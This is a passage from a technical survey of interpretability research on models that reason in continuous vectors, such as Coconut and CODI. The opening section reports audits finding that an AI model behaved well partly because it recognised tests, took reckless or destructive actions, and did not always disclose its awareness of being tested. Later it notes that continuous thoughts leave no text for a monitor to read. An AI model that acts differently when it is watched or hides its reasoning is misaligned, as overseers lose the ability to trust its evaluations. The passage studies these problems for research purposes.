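If the model misbehaves more often after the edit, but not after a random change of the same size, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. If nothing changes, the reading may be wrong, the information may be stored elsewhere in the model, or the model may recognise the test without acting differently. The edit could also remove more than intended, such as a general tendency towards caution.

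Published audits report many such readings. In June 2026, Anthropic said its interpretability analyses indicated that Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless or destructive actions were transgressive. It also found that the model did not always mention it when it was aware of being tested. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect this awareness with a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

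These figures come from a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). It argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because a judge who links a reading of the model's representations to its choice is still interpreting a correlation. A model can hold a readable representation without using it for the task, as with "Spanish" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 43 per cent figure is therefore how often the audit found signs that awareness mattered, not how often the model would have acted differently without it. Researchers could estimate the latter by rerunning the same transcripts with the representation removed.

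## Models that reason in continuous vectors

When a model writes out its reasoning, it reduces its last hidden state to a single token at each step. Continuous-thought models skip this conversion for a few steps and use the hidden state itself as the next input. These steps leave no text for a monitor to read, but researchers know in advance which vectors should carry the intermediate results.

### How Coconut and CODI work

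Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", comes from Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. A marker after the question switches the model out of writing. If the question and marker fill positions 1 to i, the model's inputs become

e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₂, …

where e(x) is the embedding of token x and hᵢ is the final-layer hidden state at position i. After a fixed number of these continuous thoughts, another marker switches the model back to text and it gives its answer. Every thought passes through all the layers, so six thoughts can add up to 72 layers to the longest chain of computation in the 12-layer GPT-2 small.

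An ordinary language model can't make good use of its own hidden states as inputs without training. Hao and colleagues train it in stages. At each stage, they replace one more written step with two continuous thoughts. For (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, the stages would be as follows.

| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 + 17 = 21, 21 * 2 = 42, 42 + 7 = 49 |
| 1 | Two thoughts, 21 * 2 = 42, 42 + 7 = 49 |
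| 2 | Four thoughts, 42 + 7 = 49 |
| 3 | Six thoughts |

The training loss covers only the remaining text and the answer, so in stage 1 the thoughts have to help the model write "21 * 2 = 42" without necessarily reproducing "4 + 17 = 21".

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it produces six thoughts and then the answer. Training minimises

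L = αL_teacher + βL_student + γL_KD,

where α, β and γ are weights. The first two terms are the usual losses for predicting text. The third is the average absolute difference between the teacher's and student's activations, over all layers, at the token just before the answer (the colon in "The answer is:"). Only the student's activations move to reduce this difference. The teacher's activation at the colon reflects the written steps, so the student has to reach a similar state without writing them. CODI also passes each thought through a small network before feeding it back.

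Shen and colleagues omit the last step, here "42 + 7 = 49", from the written reasoning, because otherwise the teacher could copy 49 to the answer and its activation at the colon would contain less of the reasoning. Keeping that step lowered CODI's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7 to 31.7 per cent. The table compares both methods on GSM8K, using GPT-2.

| | Coconut study | CODI study |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 44.1% |
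| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 43.7% |
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 19.1% |

Comparing Coconut with direct answers overstates how much the vectors contribute, because the staged training accounts for part of the gain. When Hao and colleagues kept the staged training but replaced the continuous thoughts with identical pause tokens, accuracy was 24.1 per cent. Without the staged training, Coconut scored 14.4 per cent.

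### Overwriting one thought

Continuous thoughts are convenient targets for patching because there are few of them and each is a single vector at a known position. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, describe the model as a chain of variables. For a question x and T thoughts,

h_t = f_t(x, h₁, …, h_t₋₁)

y = g(x, h₁, …, h_T),

where h_t now means the thought at step t, f_t is the computation that produces it, and g is the computation that produces the answer y. The intervention do(h_t ← v) keeps the thoughts before step t, sets thought t to v, and recomputes everything after it. With six thoughts, do(h₃ ← v) leaves h₁ and h₂ alone and produces new values of h₄, h₅, h₆ and the answer.

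This measures the total effect of the thought. If researchers instead held h₄, h₅ and h₆ at their original values, they would measure only its direct effect on the answer. In both cases, later steps can still attend to the question and the earlier thoughts, so the model may recover what the intervention removed.

The choice of v also affects what a patch can show. Setting a thought to zero can show that the model depends on something in it. Copying in a thought from another problem can identify what the model depends on, if the answer changes as expected from the other problem's value.

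### The scratchpad interpretation

A person working out (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 on paper might write down 21, read it back to get 42, and read that back to get 49. According to the scratchpad interpretation, a continuous-thought model does the same in vectors. The strongest version of this interpretation is that training on written steps leads the model to compute the same intermediate results, store each in a particular thought, and read it back when needed. The thoughts would then be a compressed version of written reasoning, and researchers could read and edit them much like text. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) notes that this view of the thoughts as an active scratchpad is widespread.

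Early evidence that continuous thoughts can encode intermediate results came from Hao and colleagues, who decoded Coconut's first thought into tokens and found that it often matched possible intermediate values in the calculation. Shen and colleagues measured how often this happens in CODI by applying the model's output matrix to its thoughts. Among problems that CODI answered correctly, the expected intermediate results appeared in the top five tokens 97.1 per cent of the time for one-step problems, 83.9 per cent for two-step problems and 75.0 per cent for three-step problems. In their worked example, thoughts that decoded to a result alternated with thoughts that decoded to nothing meaningful. *Scratchpad Thinking* describes this as a cycle in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps compute with them.

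CODI's continuous thoughts probably contain more information than the results decoded from them. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out only those results before answering, and it scored 34.0 per cent, well below CODI's 43.7 per cent.

Hao and colleagues suggested a different role for the thoughts in logic puzzles, where the model has to find a path through a network of invented categories. When they made Coconut switch to text after one thought, it spread its probability for the next category over several options, with "lempus" highest at 0.33. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. They compared this to breadth-first search, in which a program explores several paths before choosing one. Coconut solved 97.0 per cent of the puzzles, against 77.5 per cent with written reasoning. But the version with pause tokens solved 96.6 per cent, so the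 high accuracy is not evidence that the vectors carry out a search.

### Moving an intermediate result between problems

Under the scratchpad interpretation, a stored number should work in another problem that needs the same number. Researchers tested this in a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B, using 20 templates for three-step problems. In one, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The intermediate results are 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16, and the answer is 8 + 16 = 24.

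The logit lens showed 8 at the third thought and 16 at the fifth. Both kinds of intermediate result had high probabilities across 1,000 prompts, even when the final answer was wrong. The final answer did not appear in the thoughts, as one would expect if the thoughts correspond to a written chain without its last step.

The researchers then replaced one thought at a time with an average taken from other prompts. If those prompts had the same intermediate results as the original, accuracy stayed the same. If their intermediate results were different, accuracy dropped, but only when the replaced thought was the third or the fifth. Averaging over different problems removes most of what is specific to each, so the shared intermediate results are the most likely reason that accuracy stayed the same in the first case.

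In a stricter test, they replaced the fifth thought with an average for a different second result. If 20 replaces 16 in the example, the answer should become 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than after a random replacement, which rules out disruption alone as the explanation. But it still gave that answer fairly rarely, perhaps because the prompt still pointed to the original one.

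To test whether the thoughts are enough on their own, the researchers used averaging to remove the specific numbers from the prompt's activations. Accuracy fell from about 55 per cent to almost zero. Restoring the original thoughts raised it to about 20 per cent, as did using thoughts averaged over other problems with the same intermediate results. Thoughts with different intermediate results did not restore any accuracy. In this test, the intermediate results stored in the thoughts therefore account for nearly everything the thoughts contributed, but the model also relies heavily on the prompt.

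The same study gives a fairer estimate of how much the thoughts help, because its model could also answer directly. On GSM8K, the model scored 36.7 per cent when answering directly, 41.6 per cent with thoughts and 42.1 per cent with written reasoning. The thoughts helped more on MultiArith, a set of simpler word problems, where they raised accuracy from 67.8 to 83.3 per cent. They made no difference on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

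### Short chains and long chains

Word problems can contain clues that allow a model to skip steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task in which every step depends on the one before. They trained a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer by the CODI method, with six thoughts, to compute

s₁ = x₁, s_t = s_t₋₁ × x_t + 1 (mod 50),

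where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 4, 6 and 9, the bridge state s₂ is 25 and the answer s₃ is 226 mod 50, or 26.

On these two-hop problems, the logit lens gave s₂ an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six thoughts. Liang and Pan then changed one input and restored clean activations at different positions. When they changed x₂, restoring the marker before the thoughts recovered every answer, restoring the first thought recovered about 80 per cent, and restoring progressively later thoughts eventually recovered none. When they changed x₃, restoring any of the thoughts recovered no answers, but restoring the position just before the answer recovered all of them. The last input therefore reaches the answer almost directly and is combined with s₂ only there.

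Two further tests help distinguish where the model forms s₂ from where it reads s₂. In one, Liang and Pan swapped activations between problems that had the same x₃ but different values of s₂, and counted how often the answer changed to the other problem's. In the other, they stopped the answer position from attending to the thoughts and the two markers, which cut accuracy from 100 to 3.8 per cent on problems the model had solved. They then made one position visible again.

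| Position | Answer changed to the other problem's after a swap | Accuracy with only this position visible |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |
| Closing marker | 0% | 4% |

The opening marker influences the thoughts that follow, but the answer position gets almost nothing directly from it. Thought 5, by contrast, contains enough of s₂ to support 47 per cent accuracy by itself, yet swapping it changes almost nothing because the answer position can still read the original value from earlier thoughts. This is the OR case from patching, and it shows that several thoughts hold usable copies of the same number.

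On three-hop problems, the model formed both intermediate states. The state s₂ was readable in the early thoughts and s₃ near the closing marker, and patching had its effects in the same order. Most training runs showed this pattern, though in some only s₃ appeared.

With four or more hops, only the last intermediate state, or sometimes the last two, remained readable, even on chains of 31 hops. Varying the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 or using up to seven layers did not produce a longer readable sequence.

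Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information each step loses. For example, multiplying 3, 8 or 13 by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 always gives 30, so later steps cannot depend on which of the three numbers came before. A step loses information whenever its multiplier shares a factor greater than 1 with 50. Only 20 of the 49 possible multipliers share no such factor, so the chance that the last three steps all preserve all the information is about 7 per cent. A model can therefore often find the answer from a rough summary of the early steps and the exact values of the last few.

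If the modulus is a prime number, no step loses information, and this shortcut is unavailable. The table gives accuracy averaged over chains of all lengths up to 31 hops.

| Modulus | Written reasoning | CODI | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100.0% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 47 (prime) | 90.9% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 48 | 100.0% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 50 | 100.0% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

With both primes, CODI did little better than a model that answered directly, and even the last intermediate state was no longer readable. Liang and Pan found a similar pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary lookup tables. The scratchpad interpretation therefore fits this small model well on short chains but only partly on longer ones.

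They also removed parts of the training loss on 31-hop chains. Without the term that aligns teacher and student, the last intermediate state still appeared in the thoughts. It disappeared when they also removed the teacher's written reasoning. The structure seems to come from learning to write the steps, which is a reason not to expect it in a model that learns continuous reasoning without text to imitate.

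### Uneven steps and late commitment

Li and colleagues compared Coconut and CODI by training GPT-2, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and Qwen3-4B with each method. They set one thought at a time to zero and measured the flip rate, the share of final answers that changed. The flip rate reached 10 to 20 per cent or more in several models on GSM8K, but mostly stayed below 10 per cent on CommonsenseQA. It varied from thought to thought, often peaking in the middle, and was generally higher in Coconut than in CODI.

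Zero may be an unnatural value for a thought, so they repeated the test on the Llama version of CODI with five other replacements, including averages and random noise. The same thoughts remained the most sensitive. A low flip rate doesn't prove that a thought is empty, since Liang and Pan's results show that other thoughts can hold the same value.

They also made the models answer after only k thoughts. On CommonsenseQA, the models got most of the questions they could solve within the first few thoughts, while on GSM8K the number solved often kept rising up to the sixth. This number cannot fall as k increases, because a question counts as solved from the first k that gives the right answer, even if the model gets it wrong at a later k. Repeated attempts also give the model more chances to guess correctly on a multiple-choice test.

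To trace how the thoughts affect one another, Li and colleagues set thought t to zero and read the model's answer probabilities at a later thought s. The influence of t on s is

W_t,s = average KL(p_s ‖ p_s after do(h_t ← 0)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and p_s is the distribution over the tokens of the correct answer, read at thought s. For comparison, they divided written reasoning into up to six steps and did the same. In written reasoning, at least 60 per cent of the total influence went from one step to the next. In the continuous-thought models, much more of it skipped over steps, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early thought to the last. Attention makes such jumps possible, because each thought can read all the earlier ones. They fit a scratchpad, where a number can wait until it is needed, better than a chain that passes everything along step by step.

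The last experiment used yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA to find out when a model settles on an answer. Li and colleagues sampled several runs per question and kept the questions that produced both answers. They scored each thought by the smaller of the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so a low score suggests a firm choice. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a score of 0.05, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.4. The scores were low from the start when the probabilities were read from the model's own answer format, but with a probe on the thoughts they stayed much higher and fell only at the last thought.

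They conclude that the output leans towards one answer early, while the thoughts keep the alternative available until late. The probe results could also mean that the probe has trouble decoding the answer, which would also give probabilities near one half. An intervention that recovered the rejected answer from a middle thought would be stronger evidence.

### Editing early thoughts to correct errors

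Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, tested Coconut and CODI on larger models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B). They describe early thoughts as "causal hubs" with an outsized effect on the answer, and they tried to correct errors by editing z₂, the second of six thoughts.

One edit finds the most similar training problem, takes its final thought t, and rotates z₂ part of the way towards it without changing its length:

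z₂′ = ‖z₂‖ × slerp(z₂/‖z₂‖, t/‖t‖; α),

where slerp moves along the arc between two directions and α is the fraction of the way, such as 0.1. The other edit moves z₂ a small step in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely. In their causal tests, the two kinds of edit changed 21.5 and 24.1 per cent of answers.

The gains in accuracy were much smaller. On GSM8K, rotation raised Qwen3-8B from 50.4 to 51.6 per cent with Coconut and from 62.1 to 62.5 per cent with CODI. The gradient edit raised the same baselines to 52.2 and 62.9 per cent. Across all models and tasks, the two edits added between 0.4 and 1.8 points. A gain of 1.2 points on GSM8K is about 16 of the 1,319 test questions. The gradient edit, as the paper defines it, requires the correct answer, so it shows that changing z₂ can steer the model, but not that the edit could fix errors when the answer is unknown.

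Adjusting late thoughts produces similar gains. When Chang and colleagues instead adjusted the last pair of thoughts, using a linear map fitted to written reasoning, Coconut on Qwen3-8B improved to 51.9 per cent, slightly more than when they rotated z₂. The other evidence for hubs comes from cutting the sequence short. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7 per cent of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7 per cent. The rate could fall simply because fewer thoughts were removed, so the drop does not by itself show that the early ones matter most.

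Transplanting the whole sequence of continuous thoughts from one problem to another changed only 2.5 per cent of answers, whereas transplanting written reasoning changed 95 per cent. Chang and colleagues emphasise that 48.3 per cent of the thought transplants moved the model towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0 per cent for text, but 48.3 per cent is close to an even split. If almost nine in ten answers stay the same without any thoughts, much of the models' accuracy may come from what they learned in training rather than from using the thoughts as a scratchpad. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) tests this possibility with matched models that have no feedback loop.

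## What matched controls showed about continuous thoughts

A matched control is a second model that researchers train in the same way but without the feature under test. Hao and colleagues trained an early one, a pause-token version of Coconut. In 2026, further controls undermined much of the early evidence that continuous thoughts work as a search or a scratchpad.

### Stopping after fewer thoughts

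In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (April 2026), Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested how many continuous thoughts a model needs. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B with six thoughts, then cut the thoughts short and checked whether the answer changed. On GSM8K, the models needed at least some of their thoughts. On two sets of logic puzzles, including the ProsQA puzzles that Hao and colleagues used, the answers almost never changed, even with no thoughts. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47 and 98 per cent of it to reach a stable answer.

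With GPT-2, Coconut scored 98.0 per cent on ProsQA, compared with 76.0 per cent for a direct-answer model. To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models to answer in all three modes: directly, with written reasoning, or with continuous thoughts. Coconut's advantage on ProsQA disappeared, and CODI's scores with and without continuous thoughts were within 0.4 points of each other. The earlier gain therefore came from the training rather than from extra computation when answering.

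On arithmetic, where the thoughts did matter, the researchers searched the top ten tokens of each thought for a complete correct solution. They worked backwards from the answer and required each number to appear before any result that used it. When they also counted numbers in the question, they found a solution for 65 to 93 per cent of correct answers, depending on the model. Solutions from other problems appeared at most 8 per cent of the time. However, the thoughts also contained a correct solution for 24 to 36 per cent of wrong answers, so a readable solution is not always the one that determines the answer.

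A second method did not require a known solution. If a thought decodes to 30 and the question contains 10 and 3, the step may be 10 × 3. Changing 10 to 12 in the question should then change the decoded number to 36. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, 67 per cent of correct answers had a chain in which every step passed all three such tests. This is good evidence that the thoughts follow the calculation. But the test changes the question, not the thought, so it cannot show that the answer depends on the thought's content.

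### The same patterns without feedback

In June, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* compared Coconut and CODI with two main controls. The pause-token control has Coconut's format and staged training, but its thought positions receive learned vectors that are the same for every problem. The model can still compute at those positions by attending to the question, but it never feeds a hidden state back as input. The curriculum control keeps the feedback but takes 30 per cent of its training steps from a stage other than the current one.

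The researchers first looked for the breadth-first search that Hao and colleagues had proposed for ProsQA. They stopped each GPT-2 model after k thoughts, supplied the word "Every", and measured the probability the model gave each category k steps from the start. A search should begin with several candidates and then settle on one that leads to the target. The table shows how often a category leading to the target ranked first. The number in brackets measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the candidates, where 1 is perfectly even.

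| Thoughts | Coconut | Pause tokens | Coconut with mixed stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% (0.47) | 65% (0.51) | 91% (0.46) |
| 2 | 63% (0.48) | 72% (0.48) | 89% (0.32) |
| 3 | 85% (0.26) | 89% (0.23) | 87% (0.37) |
| 4 | 93% (0.14) | 97% (0.13) | 71% (0.38) |

The pause-token model shows the supposed signature of search at least as clearly as Coconut does, and the model with feedback but a different training order shows nearly the opposite pattern. After one thought, Coconut and the pause-token model gave the candidates a combined probability of about zero, so the early spread across candidates only shows how the models divided a negligible probability.

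The scratchpad pattern also appeared in the controls. The next table shows each model's accuracy and how often, averaged over thought positions, the top decoded tokens included an intermediate result of the arithmetic problem. The researchers added thought positions to the written-reasoning model only for this measurement.

| Model | GPT-2: result decoded | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama: result decoded | Llama: accuracy |
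|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 42.1% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
| Pause tokens | 62.1% | 26.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Written reasoning | 28.2% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 53.3% |

Readable results are a poor guide to accuracy. In GPT-2, the pause-token model had the most readable results and the lowest accuracy. In Llama, the mixed-stage version of Coconut had almost no readable results but was far more accurate than ordinary Coconut.

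In GPT-2, CODI's thoughts alternate between readable and unreadable, which earlier work interpreted as a cycle of storing and computing. The alternation also appears in the written-reasoning model, which had never trained with continuous thoughts. Across the first four positions, the rate of readable results was 75, 0.5, 73 and 0.4 per cent for CODI, and 52, 7, 41 and 10 per cent for the written-reasoning model. The strict alternation disappeared in the Llama version of CODI.

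These controls show that neither pattern requires feedback. The model may still use the decoded numbers, because a pause-token model can also compute an intermediate result at a thought position and use it later.

### Removing and restoring thoughts

The simplest intervention removes all the thoughts when the model answers. The table gives accuracy for the GPT-2 models.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, no thoughts | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, no thoughts |
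|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut needs its continuous thoughts for arithmetic but not for the puzzles, which agrees with Dilgren and Wiegreffe. The mixed-stage model did better at arithmetic without its thoughts. Its training probably included fully written solutions throughout, so it may have written out the steps when it had no thoughts.

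A model that succeeds without its thoughts might still use them when they are present, just as backup heads can hide the importance of the heads they replace. The researchers therefore adapted causal tracing, using a partner problem with a different answer as the corrupted input. They measured recovery as

recovery = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(corrupted),

where each KL is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean run's predictions over the answer tokens. The table shows recovery for the GPT-2 version of Coconut, calculated from the study's average divergences.

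| Positions restored | ProsQA | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| All six thoughts | 0.07 | 0.69 |

On arithmetic, the clean thoughts could largely override a prompt that pointed to a different answer. No single thought recovered more than about 0.40, so the information is spread over several of them. On the puzzles, the answer depended almost entirely on the prompt. The arithmetic result was weaker in Llama. Restoring all the thoughts recovered a lot for CODI but little for Coconut, even though removing Coconut's thoughts cut its accuracy from 33.2 to 12.1 per cent.

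### The directions that affect the answer

A thought that seems to have no effect might still contain a few directions that can change the answer. To look for them, the researchers calculated how the loss on the correct answer changes with each entry of a thought, which gives one gradient vector per problem. They stacked these vectors into a matrix and used singular value decomposition to find the smallest set of directions that captured 95 per cent of its energy (the sum of its squared singular values). If the columns of B are these directions, the intervention is

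h′ = h + (α − 1)BBᵀh.

Here BBᵀh is the part of the thought h that lies along the chosen directions. Setting α to 0 removes that part, and setting it to 2 doubles it. If h is (3, 4) and B contains only the first axis, the results are (0, 4) and (6, 4). As a control, the researchers repeated this with the same number of random directions.

In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, about 127 of the 768 directions were loss-sensitive for arithmetic. Removing them reduced accuracy from 35.7 to 9.2 per cent, while removing random directions that held a similar share of the thought's length left it at 34.6. Removing CODI's own loss-sensitive directions reduced its accuracy by about 6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

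On ProsQA, the loss was sensitive to only about 12 directions in Coconut's thoughts, and removing them had no effect. Amplifying them a hundredfold changed 34.4 per cent of the answers, compared with 1.2 per cent for random directions. The sensitive directions had this larger effect despite a smaller change to the thought. Their part made up only 2.6 per cent of the thought's length, so amplification made it about 2.6 times as long as the original thought. Twelve random directions would hold about an eighth of the length, or √(12/768), so amplifying them made a change several times larger. In CODI, amplification changed almost no puzzle answers.

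*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* concludes that models use their thoughts to different degrees, and that researchers should measure how much a thought influences the answer and along which directions. The arithmetic results support this well. The puzzle results support it less, because amplifying Coconut's sensitive directions tenfold changed only 0.2 per cent of answers. Amplifying them a hundredfold pushes the thoughts far off-distribution, so that test shows only that these directions can affect the answer. On ProsQA, a separate trace of attention outputs did find small effects from unamplified thoughts.

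### Does an influential thought change from step to step?

In the same study, researchers examined whether thoughts with more influence also follow a more complex trajectory. If each thought depended only on the one before, the sequence would be a first-order Markov chain. The researchers trained a linear map and a small neural network to predict each thought from the one to five before it, and compared their predictions with a copy of the last thought. They scored each prediction by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than the average thought, and negative for anything worse.

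In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, copying scored 0.99 on ProsQA, so the thoughts hardly changed after the first. On arithmetic, copying scored −0.66 and the neural network 0.43, so the thoughts did change, in a partly predictable way. The loss-sensitive directions also changed less on ProsQA. The average squared cosine of the angles between the directions at neighbouring thoughts was 0.97 on ProsQA and 0.51 on arithmetic, where 1 means that the two sets span the same subspace. CODI showed the same contrast between the two tasks.

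This suggests that influential thoughts evolve more, but the link did not hold in Llama. Coconut's arithmetic thoughts barely changed from step to step (copying scored 0.97), yet the model needed them. A thought can matter because it holds the same useful number throughout. Removing CODI's thoughts on ProsQA made no difference, even though they changed a lot between steps (copying scored −2.09). Change alone is therefore no better a sign of reasoning than readability is.

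The researchers note that their gradient method finds only linear subspaces and does not identify what the directions represent. Their interventions can produce off-distribution activations, and the results may be consistent with several mechanisms. They also trained a separate small model for each task, so some of the difference between arithmetic and ProsQA may come from training.

### Why zero can do more harm than noise

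A much larger model seemed to provide stronger evidence that continuous thoughts matter. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) introduced SWITCH, a version of Qwen3-8B that writes most of its reasoning but can switch to continuous thoughts partway through. (This is a different Yang from the one who wrote the two-hop study.) The model writes one marker to start a block of continuous thoughts and another to end it. Its reinforcement learning mainly rewards correct answers. SWITCH solved 79.3 per cent of the competition problems in MATH-500, compared with 46.6 per cent for a Coconut version of the same base model and 80.6 per cent for a version that wrote out all its reasoning.

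To test the continuous thoughts, Yang and colleagues replaced the hidden state that the model feeds back at every step of a block. They focused on problems that the model had solved with the help of these thoughts.

| What the model received | Accuracy on these problems |
|---|---|
| The original state | 100% |
| A random vector of the same length | 90.5% |
| No continuous thoughts at all | 81.0% |
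| A vector of zeros | 33.3% |

They took the collapse after zeroing as evidence that the thoughts carry out computation specific to the problem, but most of the 66.7-point drop seems to come from the zero vector itself, an input unlike anything the model received in training. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector has almost nothing in common with the original state, so it removes the same information as the zeros do. If the model depended on that information, the two replacements should have done similar damage. Yang and colleagues suggest that a random vector of normal length preserves the "local geometry", which would also mean that the damage from zeros does not measure the lost information.

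Zero ablation can thus make a thought look essential when the model only needs an input of normal size. The 9.5-point loss from the random vector is a better estimate of what the state's content contributes, but it is uncertain. All the losses are multiples of 1/21, so the test may have included as few as 21 problems. In that case, the model got two problems wrong with the random vector and four when the thoughts were skipped. The model had originally solved every problem in this set, so any change could only lower the score. Copying in a state from another problem would be an even better control.

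### A search that passes a transplant test

The best evidence that continuous thoughts can carry out a search comes from a small model built for the purpose. In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained five four-layer transformers from scratch on puzzles similar to ProsQA. Each puzzle lists links such as "A is B" and asks which of two candidates can be reached from a starting category. One model answered directly, one wrote out the path, and one used six pause tokens. The other two used six continuous thoughts and were trained only on questions and answers. When answering, the "full" model still had access to the puzzle, while the "bottleneck" model had access only to its thoughts.

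Training used paths of three to six links. On paths of seven to twelve links, the bottleneck model was the most accurate, closely followed by the full model. The others had learned shortcuts. For example, the correct candidate tended to have fewer incoming links, and changing only that number strongly affected the direct and pause-token models but had much less effect on the two models with continuous thoughts.

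The transplant test uses pairs of puzzles with opposite answers. In the original puzzle, one chain leads from the start to candidate A and a separate chain leads to candidate B. Cheng and Zhang swapped the destinations of two links at a chosen depth, one on each chain, so that the path from the start led to B. They then copied the thought at one step from the altered puzzle into the run on the original and let the model compute the remaining thoughts.

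If the model searches step by step, transplanting a thought should change the answer only once the search has reached the exchanged link. Before then, the search is at the same place in both puzzles. Afterwards, the transplanted thought puts the search on the other chain, and the original links lead it from there to B. Transplants should therefore redirect the answer from an early thought onwards when the exchanged link is near the start, and only from later thoughts when it is deeper.

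The bottleneck model showed this pattern clearly, the full model showed it less clearly, and the pause-token model did not show it. The pause-token result is weak evidence because the vectors that enter that model's thought positions are identical for every puzzle and it never feeds its final states back, so transplanting either the vectors or the final states can have little or no effect on later steps. The full model is a more informative comparison because it has the same feedback as the bottleneck model but also has access to the puzzle when it answers.

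Cheng and Zhang also looked for the components responsible. Eight of the bottleneck model's 20 attention heads and MLP blocks were enough to give the same answer as the whole model on 90.9 per cent of long puzzles, compared with 55.8 per cent for random sets of eight. Transplants at the fourth of eight links raised the share of redirected answers by up to 69.9 percentage points in the whole model and 63.9 in the reduced one. One head in the last layer appears to follow the links by using category A to find the statement "A is B" and copying information about B. The MLP block in that layer helps add the result to the next thought.

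The model solves puzzles with up to twelve links using six thoughts, and does about as well with five or seven, so the search does not advance exactly one link per thought. The transplant results are still much stronger evidence than the probabilities that Hao and colleagues measured, because the search explanation predicts which transplants will change the answer and which will not. The results also show that continuous thoughts can develop an ordered computation without written steps to imitate, which Liang and Pan's results had given some reason to doubt.

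The bottleneck forces the model to answer from its thoughts, which partly explains why they matter but does not explain the order in which they take effect. Coconut had no such bottleneck on ProsQA. It also started from GPT-2, whose 12 layers may be enough to find the answer while reading the puzzle. Cheng and Zhang leave open whether larger pretrained models would learn the same search.
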